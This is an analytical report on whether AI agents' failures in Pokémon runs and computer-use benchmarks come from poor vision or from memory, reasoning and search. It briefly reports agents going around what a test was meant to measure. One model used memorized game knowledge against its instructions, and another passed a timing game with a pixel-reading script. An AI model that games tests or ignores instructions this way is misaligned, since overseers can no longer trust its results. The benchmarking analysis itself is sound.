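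In Silph Co., Opus 4.5 took just over 50,000 steps to get a Card Key it needed, which was lying on the floor. It often failed to notice objects on the floor, even though the harness put a small text label on every character and item. When it did notice the key, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character. It also treated items on the floor as worthless and had trouble remembering which floors of the building it had searched.

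Better sight would have shortened the delay in Silph Co., but probably by less than a better search would have. Poor sight seems to account for less than half of the delay. A caption reading "Card Key" would have ended it almost at once, but one reading "item on the floor" might not have, because the model was ignoring items.

The longest delay, 112,000 steps, was in Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out how the switches affected the barriers, and it kept recording mistakes in its notes. Misread barriers may have led to some of those mistakes, but poor vision probably accounts for only a small part of the delay. Even with a perfect description of each screen, the model would still have had to remember which barriers were open before it pressed a switch, compare them with those open afterward, and discard notes that turned out to be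 wrong.

If poor sight caused all of the first 17,000 steps, half of those in Silph Co. and a tenth of those in the mansion, it accounts for about 53,000 of 179,000 steps, or 30%. These fractions are guesses, but under most plausible ones, Opus 4.5 lost more time to poor memory and reasoning than to poor sight.

### The switches in Victory Road

In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open barriers. Each switch appears as a small circle on one tile. Opus 4.5 reached the cave but didn't use the switches, and about two weeks later Opus 4.6 replaced it and restarted the game.

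Opus 4.6 reached a cave called Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 had used about 199,000 on the main stretches before the cave, including the mansion and 8,000 steps in an area called the Safari Zone. But Opus 4.6 was then stuck in the cave for months. It solved the first puzzle there by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, which was much less practical in the later, larger puzzles.

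Opus 4.7 noticed the switches without needing the harness's new zoom tool, and it finished the game in May 2026. One published account of the runs presents this as the case where better vision made the difference, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches that Opus 4.6 could not, which removed the last major obstacle.

Some close observers disagree. They recall Opus 4.6 noticing that the tile looked different and suggesting several explanations. Often it took the tile for an item and moved on, or dismissed it as decoration. Sometimes it guessed correctly that the tile might be a switch. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

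If this is right, Opus 4.6 perceived the tile and made its mistake afterward. A child playing for the first time doesn't know what the switches look like either, but would probably try pushing a boulder onto the one tile that looks different from the rest. Opus 4.6 rarely thought of looking for such a tile before it started pushing, and when it did, something else soon distracted it.

The observers' account is more convincing on whether Opus 4.6 could ever see the tile, because they describe specific things the model wrote, while the person who blames vision regretted not following that run closely. But the observers are relying partly on memory, and even if the model sometimes noticed the tile, it may not have done so reliably. A model that sees the circle clearly in one screenshot but not in the next ten has little reason to plan around it.

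The limit on image size probably does not explain the problem. A Game Boy screen is only 160 by 144 pixels, with floor tiles 16 pixels wide. If a harness enlarges it sevenfold, the result is 1,120 by 1,008 pixels, which Claude models before 4.7 divide into

40 × 36 = 1,440 visual tokens

This is within their limit of 1,568, and each floor tile gets 4 × 4 = 16 tokens. So a harness could have shown Opus 4.6 the circle in reasonable detail without the higher limits that came with Opus 4.7.

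A simple experiment could have tested the two explanations. The harness could have told Opus 4.6 that there was "a round mark on the floor" at a certain position. If it had then solved the puzzles, the problem would have been failing to see the mark. If it had needed the words "floor switch", the problem would have been working out what the mark meant. Nobody seems to have tried this. On current evidence, perhaps half of the delay in Victory Road was visual, and much of the rest came from forgetting and poor search.

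Seeing the switches didn't make Opus 4.7 good at the puzzles either. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

### What else changed for Opus 4.7

Along with the zoom, Hershey added a tool that let Claude save pieces of screenshots to look at later. Opus 4.7 once mistook a Pokémon Center for a shop, then used a saved picture to correct itself after it found the real shop. A tool like this could help a model that sees a switch once and then forgets what it looked like.

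Opus 4.7 could also send longer sequences of button presses in one step, so its step count is hard to compare with those of earlier models. It may have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground. With longer sequences, the random battles in Victory Road also used less of the model's context, which left more room for the puzzles.

Luck played a part as well. In earlier runs, Claude had a move called Dig, which let it leave a cave when it got stuck, and leaving reset the cave's puzzles. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, so it couldn't reset puzzles this way. But Hershey had also removed some help by then, including the critic and several hints about the visuals, so the newer harness was not easier in every way.

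No one has published full runs of the older models in the newer harness, and the evidence for each model's progress comes from one long run. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) shows how risky it is to rely on one run. It reports how long five models took to win the first badge in Pokémon Emerald using the same harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took 20 hours 45 minutes, more than three times as long as its fastest, which took 6 hours 25 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2 hours 24 minutes, and average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes.

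The harness in that comparison included route-finding software and helpers for battles and puzzles. Without a harness, leading models made almost no progress. Karten and colleagues still report that these agents are weak at working out where the player is, judging how far an action will move the player, and detecting objectives. But the models without a harness also lacked memory and planning tools, so their failure can't be attributed to poor sight alone.

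### From screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even with additional tools. The announcement doesn't give the step count, cost or number of attempts, or describe how the model kept track of its progress.

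*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Qingze Hu, 2026) describes an independent version of the run, built in about 800 lines of code. Each turn, Fable 5 received its own notes and one screenshot, enlarged by a factor of two. It could press buttons and rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns it replaced its history with a summary. The game, a Chinese translation of FireRed, kept running while the model chose its next move.

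Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It had beaten four more trainers on the next route by the 2,000-turn limit. The run supports Anthropic's claim but covers only the first of eight badges. Hu estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

The result is far better than earlier results from screenshots. *VideoGameBench* (2025) tests models on popular games using images of the screen. The best model completed 0.48% of the benchmark, according to Hu, and no model got past 0.9% of *Pokémon Crystal*.

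Harnesses also rarely show a model only the screen. Hu examined nine open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon. Several that supposedly relied on vision also gave the model coordinates or other data from the game's memory, and in one the screenshot never reached the model. Only one gave the model screenshots alone, and it stopped after 100 turns because it had no way to save notes.

### How much did Fable 5 remember?

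Hu read Fable 5's reasoning and found that the model knew much of the plot in advance. On turn 78, it planned to collect an item called Oak's Parcel, which the game first mentioned 141 turns later. It also recognized a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team. The instructions had told it not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon.

For comparison, Hu had the same model, Fable 5, play a Chinese version of Crystal in the same harness. In 763 turns, including restarts, it never got past the first route. It worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them, and it searched for gaps without getting through. Its notes suggest that it knew the plot of Crystal only in outline. Hu concludes that how well Fable 5 plays depends on how much of the game it remembers, not on how well it sees.

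The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Crystal is a Game Boy Color game with a screen of 160 by 144 pixels, while FireRed runs on the later Game Boy Advance, with 240 by 160 pixels and more detailed graphics. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu reports even faster progress in Sapphire, another Game Boy Advance game that the model knew well. Fable 5 therefore did worse in the game that had less detailed graphics and that it remembered less clearly, so these runs can't show whether graphics or memory mattered more. Failing to find a gap in a line of ledges could easily be a visual problem.

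Memory alone also can't explain the improvement between model generations. The early 2025 models could recall the beginning of Pokémon Red well, but they couldn't find the stairs in the first room. A walkthrough includes which city to visit next, but not which pixels on the current screen are a door. Fable 5 had to find doors, paths and menus in the screenshots, and it did so well enough to win a badge without the colored tiles that its predecessors relied on.

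Better sight was probably not the only cause. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 benefits much more from saved notes than Opus 4.8 does in Slay the Spire, a card game. In Hu's run, a note about ledges kept the model from repeating an early mistake. The harness may also have influenced how the model used its memory. *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* reports that Hu later found that the note-taking rule still determined some of the model's decisions, and changed the rule.

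The runs show that poor sight held back agents that had no good text to replace it, and that by mid-2026 a model could finish a long game without such text. They can't show how much of the improvement came from sight, because nobody ran the same model through a whole game with and without a full text description. They are even weaker evidence about unfamiliar places. A fan-made game from January 2026, like the one in Hu's *The Brave Wanderer*, would test that better, because the model can't have memorized a guide to it. But if a model got lost there, finding out why would require a second run with oracle perception.

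## When agents fail at computer work, is it because they cannot see the screen?

A desktop is harder for an agent to see accurately than a Game Boy screen. A 4K display has 360 times as many pixels, and a checked box may differ from an empty one by a few dozen of them. But much of a desktop is text, which models read well, and the screen mostly stays still while they choose an action. Agents may therefore fail at office work for different reasons than they did in Pokémon's Victory Road.

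### Finding the right control

ScreenSpot-Pro measures grounding separately from the rest of a task. Each question gives the model one screenshot of a professional program, such as a video editor or an engineering tool, and an instruction that refers to one control. The model answers with a point, which is correct if it falls inside the rectangle that annotators drew around the control. The rectangles cover about 0.07% of the screenshot on average, which is the area of a square 76 pixels wide on a 4K display.

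The model doesn't have to plan or remember anything, so a miss usually means that it couldn't find the control. Sometimes, though, it may not know what to look for, just as a person with perfect eyesight who has never used FreeCAD might click the wrong icon.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3%. The share of misses fell by about two thirds between the two OpenAI models, from 23.1% to 7.3%.

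Results from 2025 come from much weaker models. Shekkizhar and Cosentino had an OpenAI agent play Wordle, where the colors of the tiles are the only feedback on a guess. The agent often misjudged the colors and won about 5% of its games. The same year, the nonprofit METR estimated models' time horizons in different domains. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. Poor grounding was a plausible explanation then, but it is less plausible for a model that finds 93% of the small controls in professional software.

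### Longer tasks on a whole desktop

Agents can also do most short computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of a benchmark whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. They include preparing purchase orders, editing a video and filling in a visa application. The agent works with ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites built for the benchmark to resemble real email, banking and chat services. It sees the computer through screenshots and can take at most 500 steps. Scoring software then checks the computer's final state against about 27 checkpoints per task. A language model judges the few that code can't check, which make up 12% of the total score.

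The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for each one. The two together show how far the unfinished tasks got. Claude Opus 4.8 earned full credit on 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% over all of them, so its other tasks averaged

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

| Model | Strict | Partial | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
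| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |

The typical unfinished task earned less than half of its credit, so near misses don't explain these results. Strict scoring does penalize near misses heavily, since an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently, would finish only about a quarter of its tasks.

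Agents do much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% of the shorter tasks and none of the longer ones.

### What went wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* describes a run of a task in which the user wants to be reimbursed for attending a conference. The agent has to find the account codes in a policy document, take the amounts from emailed receipts, match them with bank records, and look up the user's employee number in an old expense report. One receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The run took 493 steps and scored 0.76. It lost credit for problems with the location used for a daily allowance and for a few images missing from the attachments, neither of which sounds much like an inability to read the screen.

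The cause of failure is less clear in another task, where the agent fills in a purchase order while a manager keeps changing the rules in a chat channel. Partway through, the spending limit for hardware rises from $1,000 to $2,000 and the approved vendor changes. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet, and Opus 4.7 missed a late approval. New messages appear as small notifications in a corner of the screen, with the text cut off. An agent could fail to see a notification, or see it and carry on with its plan. The paper leans toward the second explanation and describes agents as treating messages like background noise.

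Overall, it concludes that agents can operate the screen and write code but lose track of the task. They drop constraints, miss information that arrives late, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it. They also spend less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

Vision looks more important in the paper's appendix than in this summary. GPT-5.5 annotated the runs of four models, and people checked its annotations. One label, "GUI/visual grounding issue", applies if the agent misread, missed or couldn't reliably use something visible, and this led to wrong actions or uncertainty. A run can have several labels.

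| Problem in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding issue | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Drifted from the plan or goal | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Stopped too early | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Final result not exact | 85% | 84% | 90% | 95% |

Nearly half of Opus 4.7's runs contained a visual problem. This is compatible with the paper's diagnosis only if agents usually recovered or would have failed anyway. Both are likely to some extent. In a run of about 300 steps, a single stretch of misplaced clicks could count as a visual problem without affecting the outcome.

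GPT-5.5's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that it sees better. It worked mostly through code and operated the visible interface as a person would in only 27% of its runs, compared with 81% for Opus 4.7. It also annotated its own runs.

### Handled, Blocked and Untested

The researchers tagged each task with the difficulties it contains. Forty-five tasks require visual or spatial precision, 43 depend on information that the instructions don't state, and six involve a screen that changes while the agent is deciding what to do. A low score on tasks with a given tag doesn't show that the tagged difficulty caused the failures, because an agent may fail at the login page and never reach the step that requires visual precision.

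To deal with this, the researchers gave each run a label for each difficulty. "Handled" means the agent reached the difficulty and got past it, perhaps with a reasonable workaround. "Blocked" means it reached the difficulty and failed because of it. "Untested" means it never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut around it.

In one example from the appendix, GPT-5.5 reached an interactive puzzle but failed after repeated attempts because it couldn't reliably find the pieces and drag them into place. This run is labeled Blocked for visual-spatial precision. In another, GPT-5.5 got a passing score on Chrome's built-in dinosaur game by writing a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. That run is labeled Untested because it doesn't show whether the agent could have reacted in time by looking at screenshots. A plain score would have counted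 it as a success on a task with a moving screen.

From this analysis, the paper concludes that all current agents are weak at recovering and maintaining hidden state. By this it means unstated information, long lists of items, conflicting sources, and requirements that change during the task. It also calls these the lowest-scoring difficulties. The raw scores in its appendix don't bear that out:

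| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5.5, partial | Claude Opus 4.7, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that keeps moving | 6 | 57.8% | 36.1% |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | 51.2% | 43.9% |
| Editing images, video or 3D models | 30 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 37.5% | 43.2% |
| Requirements that change | 10 | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Unstated information | 43 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| Conflicting sources | 39 | 51.4% | 48.0% |
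| Many items to track | 43 | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| **All tasks** | **108** | **49.5%** | **49.1%** |

Three of Opus 4.7's four lowest scores were on tasks with visual difficulties. It scored above its average on tasks with unstated information and on tasks with many items. GPT-5.5 shows no such pattern, and scored slightly above its average on tasks that required visual precision.

The labels are better evidence about causes than the scores are, for the reasons the paper gives. But the scores allow a rough estimate of how much the need for visual precision hurt Opus 4.7's performance. If it averaged 49.1% overall and 43.9% on the 45 tasks that require precision, it must have averaged about 53% on the other 63. If it had done as well on the precision tasks as on the others, its overall score would have risen by less than 4 points, while it fell 51 points short of a perfect score. This estimate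 may be too high because tasks that need precision also tend to involve unfamiliar software, or too low because the other 63 tasks also require some reading of the screen.

### Tasks that people find easy

*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents struggle with many tasks that are easy for people, and it links this gap to perception and timing. A person can easily close a moving pop-up or glance at an edited picture, while an agent working from occasional screenshots can do neither reliably. The researchers called a task easy for people if two annotators estimated that a skilled person would need under 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents.

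These percentages are based on very few tasks. The paper's reported shares of easy, medium and hard tasks fit a total of 108 only if 9 tasks were easy for people, 61 were medium and 38 were hard, so 11.1% is one task out of nine.

The threshold for agents was also hard to meet. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3, averaged only about 22% across the benchmark. If the three stronger models completed a task perfectly and these two scored zero, the task would average 60% and count as medium.

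The underlying idea may still be right. METR's work on software tasks found that success depends mainly on how long a task takes a person. On this benchmark, longer tasks took agents more steps, and 44% of the easy tasks, 57% of the medium ones and 76% of the hard ones were hard for agents. Something besides length must make a twenty-minute task hard for an agent. Perception is a reasonable candidate, but nine tasks are too few to distinguish it from other causes, such as the models' unfamiliarity with a program.

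### Seen correctly, clicked too late

In one of the tasks with a moving screen, a user wants to book the Deluxe Suite at a hotel in Paris. A pop-up offering $88 off drifts across the search results, and the agent has to close it before it can reach the hotel. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the Close button and works out its coordinates correctly, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. In three successive screenshots, the pop-up is at the upper right, the lower left and the middle right.

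In a hypothetical example, a button 24 pixels wide moves at 100 pixels per second, and a model takes five seconds to respond to a screenshot. A click aimed at the button's center in the screenshot misses if it comes more than 0.12 seconds later, so the model's click lands 500 pixels behind the button's center. More accurate grounding wouldn't help, because the model had already located the button exactly in the screenshot.

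The paper argues that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for this gap when the target moves continuously. That seems too strong, because in a run labeled "Handled" in the appendix, Opus 4.7 got past the same pop-up and reached the checkout page. The delay makes a direct click unreliable, but an agent can try again or look for another way to the page.

A late click is a failure of vision only if seeing includes following movement. The agent extracted everything in the picture, but it looked at the screen only once every few seconds, while people watch continuously. By that standard, an agent that works from still pictures sees badly by design, however good its encoder is. The same limitation appears without time pressure in a task where agents have to imitate the editing of a video. They extracted still frames, which showed the titles and the split screen but not how long each transition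 lasted.

Faster models reduce the delay without improving perception. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on this benchmark, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This speedup helps with a countdown that lasts half a minute, but probably not with a button that moves after a fraction of a second.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, suggest a way to measure timing that doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. It counts the agent's opportunities to act instead of seconds. If a control stays usable for R opportunities and the agent clicks it correctly on opportunity r, its slack is

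(R − r + 1) / R

and a miss counts as zero. An agent that has five chances to click a countdown link and uses the fourth gets (5 − 4 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. A benchmark that reported this number would separate agents that act just in time from those with time to spare.

Timing can't explain much of the low average on this benchmark, since only 6 of the 108 tasks have a moving screen. It would matter more for an agent that had to monitor live dashboards or take part in an auction.

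### A bracket and some spiders

In another task, the agent has to rebuild a support bracket in FreeCAD from a PDF of an engineering drawing. In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* describes, the agent studied the drawing from several sides and identified four large holes at the corners and two small ones. It wrote a script to generate the bracket, compared the result with a reference picture, and revised the script twice. After 202 steps, the bracket looked right. The holes and overall dimensions were mostly correct, but the diameter of the main cylinder and a U-shaped slot were wrong, and the run scored 0.35.

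An agent could get a diameter wrong by misreading the number on the drawing, by reading it correctly but attaching it to the wrong edge, or by getting both right and then using a different value a hundred steps later. The first is a perception error and the third is a memory failure. The second is only partly a perception error, because deciding which edge a dimension line belongs to requires both following the line and knowing how such drawings work. The paper finds that agents don't keep a stable match between the features of the part and their dimensions, which favors the second and third explanations.

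The agent made things worse by checking its model against the reference picture by eye, since a cylinder a few millimeters too wide looks fine that way. Measuring the diameter in FreeCAD and comparing it with the drawing would have caught a forgotten or misapplied dimension, but it would have caught a misread one only if the agent read the drawing correctly the second time.

Giving the agent a written list of every feature and its dimensions would settle whether poor vision causes its failures on this task, but the paper reports no such test.

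Vision is more clearly at fault in a video-editing task. A user who is afraid of spiders wants every spider in a 19-second game video covered with black and everything else left alone. The agent looked at sample frames, estimated where the spiders were, and wrote a script that placed 14 black boxes, each at a fixed position for part of the video. About eight seconds in, the box is on the right side of the picture while the spider is on the left. A little earlier, a box hides about 30% of the frame, including much that isn't a spider. The run scored 0.69.

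This agent understood the request, chose a suitable tool, and kept the video's length and frame rate correct. The paper therefore calls the failure one of visual understanding rather than software use. That is fair, but the agent also failed partly because it examined too little of the video. Fourteen boxes over 19 seconds is about one every 1.4 seconds, which is long enough for a spider to walk out from under its box. Examining more frames would have helped even without better vision, though each frame uses tokens.

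### Later scores

The failure analysis covers models from the first half of 2026, and several later ones have since scored higher. Their results come from different versions of the test:

| Model | Score | Credit | Version of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | Strict | All 108 tasks, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | Strict | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Partial | Offline subset, August 2026 |
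| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Partial | Offline subset, August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Partial | Offline subset, August 2026 |

The figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's system card, and those for the offline subset, which leaves out tasks that need internet access, come from OpenAI. The benchmark's developers advise comparing results only within the same release, and a partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finished. The figures therefore don't show that agents went from finishing a fifth of the work to finishing almost three quarters. If Astra's unfinished tasks averaged 43%, as Opus 4.8's did, a partial score of 72.6% would mean that it finished about 52% of its tasks. If they averaged 65%, it would have finished only about 22%.

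The last three rows do share the same tasks and kind of credit, so they can be usefully compared with ScreenSpot-Pro. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, missed clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two thirds, while the credit missing on long tasks fell by a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. That fifth also includes the effects of other improvements in the new model, such as better memory for long tasks. So trouble finding small controls can't explain most of the credit that Sol lost. But a clicking test leaves out other parts of perception, such as judging an edited photograph or following a spider.

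### One reading error in 1,287 steps

Few studies count misreadings directly. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so for one phone app. It has 557 tasks in simulated versions of 17 popular apps, and the best of 19 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of them. Some tasks require numerical reasoning, such as finding the cheapest item above a certain rating. The agent must read the right values from the screen and then compare, count or add them, and it can fail at either step.

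The researchers checked by hand whether failures came from perception or reasoning. They tested three agents of different strength (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on the shopping app JD, which has more numbers on its screens than any other app in the benchmark. The agents failed 62 of their 81 attempts at the app's numerical tasks. For every step of the failed attempts, the researchers compared the values the agent read with those on the screen. They found one error of perception or extraction in 1,287 steps, and almost all the other errors were in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the one perception or extraction error and also failed the most tasks, 25 out of 27.

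This gives a rate of about 0.08% per step, much lower than the 1% in the earlier compounding-error calculation. At that rate, if every misreading were fatal, 78% of runs would still be intact after 318 steps. But one error is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The data are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.43%, at which only about a quarter of such runs would stay intact.

The audit also made the screen easy to read in several ways. A phone screen of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels needs 39 × 69 = 2,691 visual tokens on the newer Claude models, well within their limit, so Opus 4.7 could receive it at full size. Prices on a shopping app are large, printed and meant to be noticed. The software also drew numbered boxes around the elements on the screen, so the agents could choose a number instead of working out coordinates. The original version of M3A, the agent design that the study adapted,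 also gives the model a text list of the elements. If the adapted version kept this list, the agents may have read some of the prices there instead of in the image. Feng and colleagues note that their result needs confirming on other apps.

Agents can also miss information without misreading a value. In one task in the simulated Amazon app, the agent has to add up the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The correct total is 3,118.98, and no agent found it. Their answers clustered around 1,698.98, 1,848.98 and 2,868.98, all too low, which suggests that they stopped before reaching the end of the list. They may have read every price they used correctly, but they needed to scroll further to see the missing ones, and better vision wouldn't have fixed that.

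### Where perception errors grow

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about perception. Its 100 tasks come from customer service and creative work, and the agents have 324 software tools for handling documents, images, audio and video. In a typical creative task, the agent makes slides that match a template, looks at the rendered result, and fixes any errors. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41% of the tasks, while people completed 94%.

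Agents failed most often by choosing the wrong tool, leaving out a necessary operation or passing invalid settings, none of which are problems of sight. Once a model got the basic operations right, a larger share of its failures came from perception and from reasoning across pictures, sound and text. Models missed fine visual details, misjudged positions, or matched a line of speech with the wrong moment in a video. Many also edited an image or a slide and stopped without looking at the result.

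The two studies differ first in what the agents had to see. Reading a printed price is among the easiest visual tasks for current models, but checking whether text overlaps a picture on a slide is much harder for them because it depends on exact positions.

The two studies also count different things. Feng and colleagues divided the number of values an agent misread by the number of steps. Liu and colleagues sorted whole failures into categories, and their perception category includes drawing the wrong conclusion from something the model saw or heard. Dividing by steps makes errors look rare, because an agent takes about twenty steps in a failed shopping task, and misreading a single value may be enough to make it fail.

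As with the geometry diagrams, perception errors make up a larger share of failures when a model's other skills improve, even if its perception stays the same. A model that makes fewer tool errors also gets further into its tasks, where it can misread images it previously never reached.

So the studies don't really contradict each other. Reading text and numbers from an ordinary app seems to cause few failures in strong models, but work with pictures, layouts and video causes more.

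### When nothing on the screen changes

The answer also depends on how researchers classify failures in which an agent doesn't notice that its action had no effect. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, because the agent had succeeded or the task was impossible. They attributed 35.2% of the 122 genuine failures to planning, 39.3% to checking and feedback, and only 13.9% to carrying out actions. Clicks on the wrong control or coordinates accounted for 9 failures, or 7%.

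This is weaker evidence that vision is a minor problem than it looks, because the largest group of failures could also be visual. In these 36 failures, agents repeated an action while nothing on the screen changed. One clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". The study classifies these as failures of feedback, but detecting changes is part of perception. An agent that can't tell two screenshots apart would behave this way, as would one that sees that the page is the same and can't think of anything better to do. Vision would account for 45 of the 122 failures (37%) if all 36 were visual, and 7% if none were.

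The categories are also hard to apply consistently. When two language models labeled all the runs, their labels usually agreed on whether a failure was genuine but only moderately on its cause.

Fixing this kind of failure may not require better vision. Dong and colleagues suggest scanning the records of finished runs for repeated actions followed by identical screens, which takes no model time. A harness could make the same comparison while the agent is working and give it a text message that its last click changed nothing. The harness would have to allow for pages that are still loading.

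## Can an agent avoid the need for vision by reading text and writing code?

When a harness compares two screenshots and sends the agent the message "your last click changed nothing", text replaces a small part of the agent's vision. If text could replace the rest, poor vision would matter little for office work. Most of what a desktop displays starts out as text and numbers inside a program, and an agent that reads them directly won't mistake a blurred 6 for an 8.

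### One file, deleted two ways

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2026) shows two agents deleting the same video, backup_funny_zebra.mp4, from an Android phone. One agent works from screenshots. It opens the Files app, uses a menu to reach the Movies folder, searches for the file and confirms the deletion. This takes seven steps, and at each one the agent has to find the right place on the screen.

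The other agent uses a command line, which accepts typed instructions and returns text. It connects to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for software developers. It lists the contents of the Movies folder, deletes the file by name, and lists the folder again to check that the file is gone. This takes three steps, and the agent never receives a picture.

An agent working from the accessibility tree would go through the Files app much as the screenshot agent does, but it would pick "Movies, folder" from a list. If the video were on a storage website, the agent could run a script that presses the delete button beside the file name, or delete the file with a single request to the website's API.

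An agent that uses the tree still goes through the app's menus and dialogs. Commands and APIs bypass them, along with any safeguards they contain. For example, the Files app asks for confirmation before it deletes a video, but the remove command normally doesn't.

### What accessibility trees get wrong

Agents usually receive the tree as one long list. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes several faults in these lists. A dialog that blocks the rest of the page is listed alongside the elements it blocks, with nothing to show which is in front. One visible element may have several entries, hidden elements may still be listed, and long paragraphs take up much of the model's input.

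Their program rewrites the list in three stages. First, it separates dialogs from the background, partly by checking which elements have just appeared and partly by looking for words such as "cookie". Next, it merges duplicates, shortens long text, and replaces the position of each element's top left corner with that of its center, which is safer to click. Finally, it groups the elements into regions of the screen.

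The researchers tested the rewritten list on 358 tasks from the original OSWorld, using the open model Qwen3-VL-32B. The model completed 15.6% of the tasks with the ordinary list and 20.7% with the rewritten one, a gain of about 18 tasks. The rewritten list used 22% as many tokens. None of the three stages used alone did better than the ordinary list.

When a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page, the agent given the ordinary list tried to use the page behind the dialog. With the rewritten list, it set the switches in the dialog, confirmed them and went on to the booking. A person can see at a glance which window is in front, but the program had to infer this from indirect clues.

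With screenshots alone, the model completed 7.0% of the tasks. This probably understates what it can do by sight, because each attempt was limited to 15 steps. The *A11y-CUA Dataset* paper cites a score of 41.4% on OSWorld for models in the same series with 100 steps. The program's rules for grouping elements are also specific to each application, so unfamiliar software would need new rules.

Text also helps a stronger agent. When Liu and colleagues added TACTILE to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, its success rate on Mac tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about 10 percentage points where programs described their controls well and 5.6 points where the descriptions were missing or unreliable. TACTILE also uses text recognition and vision, so the gain can't all be attributed to the accessibility tree. Liu and colleagues warn that real trees leave out content such as canvases and remote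 desktops, and are often out of date or misleading.

### Commands against the screen

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of agents that work through the screen and agents that work through the command line. It tested both on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and starting files, and the same software checked the final result. The screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents could not edit the files directly and could make changes only through "skills", ready-made commands for each program from an open-source project called CLI-Anything.

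The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. The gap is much wider when the same model is tested both ways. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% through the command line, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% using the screen and 24.3% using the command line.

Much of the gap came from missing commands. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks on the results. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 read the checking software and add or repair commands until the skills could satisfy every check. With the extended skills, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3% of the tasks. This is an upper bound, because the repairs relied on the same checks later used to grade the agent. A developer who writes commands for real users doesn't know in advance which details of a file will matter.

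| Kind of work | By screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Extended commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
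| **All 12 kinds** | **59.1%** | **48.2%** | **69.3%** |

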